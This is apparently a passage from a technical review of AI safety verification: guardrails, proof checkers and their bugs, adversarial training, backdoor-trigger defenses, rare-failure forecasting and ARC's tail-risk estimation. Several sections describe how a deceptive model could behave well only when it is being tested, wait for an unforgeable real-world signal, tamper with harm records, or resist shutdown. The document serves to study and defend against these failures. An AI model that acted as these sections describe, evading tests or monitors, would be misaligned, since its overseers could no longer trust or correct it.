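The failure probability δ comes from randomness in the data rather than from random choices by the checker. If misleading data exclude the true theory from the top set, the limit may be too low at many later decisions, including the critical one. Repeating the calculation on the same data gives the same answer, so it doesn't reduce this risk, whereas each new trial of Freivalds' check at least halves the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

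Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features increase the reward, so there are 1,024 possible rules. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps.

When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' estimates of harm.

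The theorem requires α to be at the very cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely rules and δ at 1%, α must be below about 0.00001, and any α above 0.001 has no guarantee at all.

Averages can mislead here too. For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the probability of harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mostly for safer actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger.

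An agent might also tamper with whatever records harm. Until it does, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well. A small enough α probably keeps both in the top set, and the guardrail can then block the first attempt if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

An operator can test the assumptions by comparing the number of harms with the sum of the limits for all accepted actions. If the number of harms is clearly higher, an assumption has failed. This test works for frequent minor harms, but it gives no warning if the first harm is catastrophic.

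### A million decisions and repeated attempts

Even tiny risks add up over many decisions. The *union bound* states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. With 20 trials of Freivalds' check per decision, the bound for a million decisions is 1,000,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or 95%, which is almost useless as a promise that no wrong answer ever gets through. More trials solve this cheaply:

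| Trials per decision | Highest chance of accepting a wrong answer on one decision | Union bound for a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 95% |
| 27 | 1 in 134 million | 0.75% |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 0.00009% |

The middle column applies to the critical decision no matter how many decisions come before it, but only if the system gets one attempt. If an attacker can submit 1,000 wrong answers for that decision, the risk with 20 trials rises to about 0.1%. The designer should therefore count attempts rather than decisions, or limit retries.

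The Bayesian guardrail's δ covers the whole run and every possible action, so further attempts don't increase it. But the threshold C applies separately to each accepted action. Bengio and colleagues point out that if 25 actions each have a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 93%. Keeping the total chance of harm below 1% over a million decisions would require a C of about one in 100 million.

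In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the limits, and its mistakes could make repeated attempts dangerous again. An agent that proposes enough actions may find one whose risk the network badly underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### When nobody can write the check

For many answers, human judgment is the only standard of correctness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. The goal is for a single AI to prove that the contract is acceptable while a person judges only a few passages, without a second AI to argue against it.

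They cite a proof that this is impossible in general. If the outcome depends on every one of many unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all. Their own protocols work when the outcome stays the same even if a small share ε of the judgments is wrong. One needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, but it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

If a contract involves 10,000 judgments and can tolerate errors in 1% of them, the person has to make about 100 judgments, ignoring constant factors. If one bad clause can ruin the whole contract, ε has to be below one in 10,000, and the person has to make about as many judgments as there are clauses, which eliminates the saving.

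Even a perfect checker needs the right specification. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. The communities ran several proof checkers and also confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis and that the code proved exactly that statement. No one had to read all 17 million lines to confirm this.

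A valid formal proof establishes only its formal statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Anyone relying on the written proof would need to check it separately. Similarly, a proof that a controller keeps the grid's voltage in range doesn't protect against a cyberattack that leaves the voltage normal.

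### Errors in the checker

Even if a checker's design is sound, a bug can make it accept a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an old problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean's main checker and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

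Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) is skeptical of second checkers, noting that none is known to have caught an error the first checker missed. De Moura still considers them worthwhile because the false proof needed two separate bugs, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Both points are reasonable, but they apply more to accidental bugs than to an attacker who searches for two bugs that work together.

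More random trials don't help against a bug, because the same wrong answer can pass every one. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attacker knows of a usable bug, the expected loss at the critical decision could be 1,000, and going from 20 trials to 40 would barely change it.

Lean now includes a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura warns that bugs could remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run. Lean also includes a version in another programming language, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

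Using a language model as the checker is riskier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a false claim that survives each round of questioning with probability q survives T rounds with probability q^T. With q at 50% and 20 rounds, that is again 2⁻²⁰. But the formula assumes that the rounds are independent, and a model that lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw may miss it 20 times in a row. The paper therefore doesn't claim formal soundness and tests only whether the method separates reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. An operator can measure q by submitting answers known to be wrong, but an attacker will look for kinds of errors the operator didn't think to test.

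## Examining a trained model for rare or triggered failures

An examiner who must approve a model before it is used has to judge the whole model, whereas a checker judges one answer at a time. As the first section explained, bounds on a learning algorithm's errors don't apply directly to a finished network. The examiner can, however, run the model on any input and read its weights. The hardest failures to find depend on a *trigger*, a rare input or situation that causes a model that otherwise works well to fail. In the worst case, the trigger is a situation nobody can simulate, such as having real control of a national power grid.

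### Searching for failures and training them away

The most direct method is *adversarial training*, in which people or programs look for inputs that cause failures and developers train the model on what they find. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how reliable this could make a system. One language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers counted each injury it missed as a catastrophe. They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote passages containing injuries that the classifier would miss, then GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and finally the contractors used a tool that suggested which words to change.

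After retraining, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure, up from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Reliability on ordinary stories did not measurably improve. The original classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious continuations, and the retrained versions missed 2 or 3. These low rates were partly due to a strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. Some failures remained, and the researchers found more blatant ones than the contractors had, partly by using different strategies.

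An extra 13 minutes of work is little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Adversarial training also doesn't cover a trigger that nobody can simulate, because the searchers can't present it to the model. If they found no failures, they still couldn't tell whether the model was safe or would fail when the real trigger occurred.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points to latent adversarial training as a successor to adversarial training. This method alters a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, so it can train the network against a failure without an input that causes it. But the altered activations still have to resemble those the real trigger would produce.

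### Spotting a trigger when it arrives

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are planted triggers that no efficient test can find. When a trigger takes effect, however, the defender has it in hand, because it is the model's current input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study whether the defender can recognize it then. They work with models that give yes-or-no answers, and define a game with four steps:

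1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and a clean model f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from D.
3. The attacker picks an altered model f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger but may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger. The defender can read the whole model and has to identify which pair it is.

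No method could help the defender beat a coin flip if the attacker could see the trigger before picking the clean model. For example, in the class from earlier sections, each rule sounds the alarm on exactly one of a million cases. The attacker could pick a clean model that sounds the alarm on the trigger and an altered one that sounds it on some other random case. Either way, the defender would almost always receive a model with one random alarm case and an input on which it does not sound the alarm, and so could not tell which model it had.

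If the attacker has to commit to the clean model first, the clean model almost certainly raises no alarm on the random trigger. The altered model must therefore raise one, so the defender can reject any input that sets off the alarm.

For other classes, the result depends on the VC dimension d, the measure of a class's flexibility from the section on abstention. With unlimited computing power, the defender's lowest possible chance of error is on the order of dε, capped at 50%, the error rate of guessing.

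To predict how the clean model would answer the current input, the defender runs the suspect model on a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs and gives the answers to a learner, which makes the prediction. The sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the two models disagree. The defender repeats this with many fresh samples and rejects the current input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer to it. The chance of error is provably at most about 15dε.

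With d = 10 and a trigger that changes one answer in a million, the bound is 0.015%. Rarer triggers are harder to catch in ordinary testing, but they are easier to catch here because the attacker can change less of the model's behavior. But for a large network, the VC dimension d is probably at least the number of parameters. If d is a billion, the bound falls below 1% only for triggers that affect fewer than one input in 1.5 trillion.

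The voting method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class with an efficient learner has an efficient defense, but that the class of all polynomial-size circuits has no efficient defense under cryptographic assumptions.

Some classes allow a much faster method that inspects how the model reached its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, the tree has 1,000 leaves and the trigger changes fewer than one answer in a trillion. If the clean and altered trees give different answers to an input after j and k questions, they disagree on at least a share 2^−(j+k) of all inputs. An input with the trigger must therefore reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in one of the two trees. A random input goes that deep in the clean tree with probability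 at most 1,000 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.1%. The defender can reject every input that goes that deep and be wrong at most 0.1% of the time.

These defenses examine the live input, so no one has to simulate the trigger beforehand. But the guarantee assumes that the trigger is drawn at random from a distribution the defender can sample. If a model learns during training to behave well only under supervision, its trigger was not drawn that way. Christiano and colleagues identify this as the flaw in using the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They are also wary of any defense that trains new models for comparison, because similar training could produce the same deception. The new models would then respond to the trigger as the old one does, and the defender would not detect the problem.

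### Forecasting from near misses

If a model has no hidden trigger, its near misses can indicate how often it will fail later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behavior. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, so a single refusal is weak evidence about that query.

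They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. For example, if Q(n) is 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ at n = 1,000, the exponent halves each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻² at n = 10,000 and 10⁻¹ at n = 100,000. The method fits this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

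Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on several Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

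They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would help it avoid a shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. The simpler method's error in those cases was 18 points.

The experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and attackers who adapt to the model violate that assumption. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability during deployment. A value well above the forecast would show that something had changed.

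The forecast fails when nobody can simulate the trigger. It needs queries that come close to causing the failure, but a model that responds only to the real situation may produce no near misses at all. The ten highest scores would then reflect the model's ordinary weaknesses, and monitoring would show nothing unusual until the trigger occurred.

### Estimating the probability of an output that no sample contains

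Suppose a model produces a certain output on one random input in a billion. A sample of 65,536 inputs has a 0.007% chance of including such an input, so the estimated probability will almost certainly be zero, just as it would be if the true figure were one in a trillion. Wu and Hilton compare two ways to get more information from the same number of runs.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the output common, then corrects for the change with density ratios, as importance weighting does. Suppose a search finds a distribution that makes every relevant input 500 million times as common. If the output then appears in about 50 of 100 samples, its estimated probability under the original distribution is (50/100) × (1/500,000,000), or one in a billion. The correction is exact on average, but the search has to find inputs that produce the output.

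*Activation extrapolation* doesn't need any such inputs. Its main version records the network's final activations on n random inputs and splits each record into two parts, one of which points in a direction that favors the output. If the parts are independent, the method can combine any first part with any second part, so n records give n² artificial ones. For example, 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion.

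Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. For each kind, they picked 256 target tokens that a model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and allowed each approach only 65,536 runs.

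Two versions of importance sampling did best. One adjusts each input token separately and worked better on the smallest model. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, which can capture interactions between tokens, and worked better on larger models. Activation extrapolation came next, and a simple bell-curve fit was barely better than giving every target the same estimate.

This ranking depends on how the researchers scored the estimates. Their score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the results using the true probabilities, which an examiner wouldn't have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that step and found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest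 outputs.

Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that estimates the probability of the rare output in stages. It estimates how often activations pass a first threshold, then how often those pass a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the results. Nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each would give one in a billion. This method was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older extrapolation method did better when underestimates counted more. An overestimate may delay the release of a safe model, while an underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous one, so the older method's bias could be an advantage in critical decisions.

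The new method draws activations from an approximate distribution, and its worst underestimates came from a poor match between that distribution and the real activations. An examiner can look for such errors by comparing the method's estimates for more common outputs with direct counts, though a method that passes this check can still fail on rarer outputs.

All these estimates apply to a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton suggest making this distribution wide enough to give every possible input a nonzero probability. If a model always fails on an input x, its overall failure probability is at least the probability of x, so a reliable upper bound below the probability of x would rule out that failure.

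The probabilities that need estimating are far smaller than those tested. If each of the 48,262 tokens in the experimental models' vocabulary is equally likely, a particular 100-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸, whereas the experiments stop at 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling would miss a trigger that nobody can simulate unless its search happened to reach it. Activation extrapolation could in principle account for such a trigger, but only if ordinary activations contain enough information about what the trigger would do.

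### Reasoning from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes to estimate such probabilities from the structure of the network. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a simple example. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. But if a single trigger activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%, and an estimate that ignores the trigger could be too low by a factor of 10³⁸.

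ARC argues that rough estimates might still expose a deceptive model, because such a model has to judge whether it is being tested and will probably get this wrong occasionally. An honest model is very unlikely to carry out a complex catastrophe by accident, so even a tiny probability that a model does so deliberately would distinguish the two. The argument is weaker if the real situation contains evidence that no test can reproduce, such as a digital signature that only the real operator can produce, because a model that waits for that evidence may never mistake a test for the real situation.

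The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) current program relies on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, states the conjecture for networks with random weights. For any architecture and level of precision, some *mechanistic* estimator should do at least as well as sampling, on average over those networks. "Mechanistic" has no exact definition yet, but the main idea is that such an estimator doesn't rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

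In the account's example, each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, is scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and the scores add up to 40. Sampling treats the rest as similar, so it gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next. The expected total for the unchecked numbers is then zero, so the estimated average is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

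A million good answers in testing don't show that a model will answer well elsewhere. An estimator has to find evidence for that in the weights. This standard is right for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test, but it requires the analysis to establish much more.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of a basic type of network with random weights without running a single input. Their method starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes the distribution's averages, correlations and finer details. They prove that, for a network n units wide, the method can reach a sufficiently small error about n times faster than sampling.

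In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. For rare events, with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% using about as much computation as 5,700 samples. But with eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Trained networks have structure that random weights don't, and nobody has yet extended these results to them. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can match any other method if it has access to the training process. ARC plans to watch training, record structure as it forms in the weights and give that information to the estimator. Developers would then train the model to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe.

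ARC also proposes watching training to get around the cryptographic limit. It could be impossible for any efficient examiner to find a finished network's structure, but the record of how that structure formed might reveal it. According to the personal account, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example of this step. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimators, but the contest is for random networks.

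The plan also needs a description of real inputs and a way to recognize a catastrophe. In this account, sampling is an acceptable way to describe the inputs, because nobody has optimized the world to deceive the examiner, whereas training may have optimized the model to do so. Sampling seems reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose inputs to cause failures. ARC's earlier paper assumes a detector that catches a reasonable share of catastrophes, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to build one.

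If all these parts worked, the estimate could cover a trigger that nobody can simulate, because the method never has to run the model in that situation. The description of the inputs would still have to give the situation some probability, and the estimator would have to account for the structure in the model that responds to it. If it missed that structure, the estimate would be too low. Developers could test for this by planting triggers in test models and checking whether the estimates rise, but an estimator that detects planted triggers may still miss one that arose in training.
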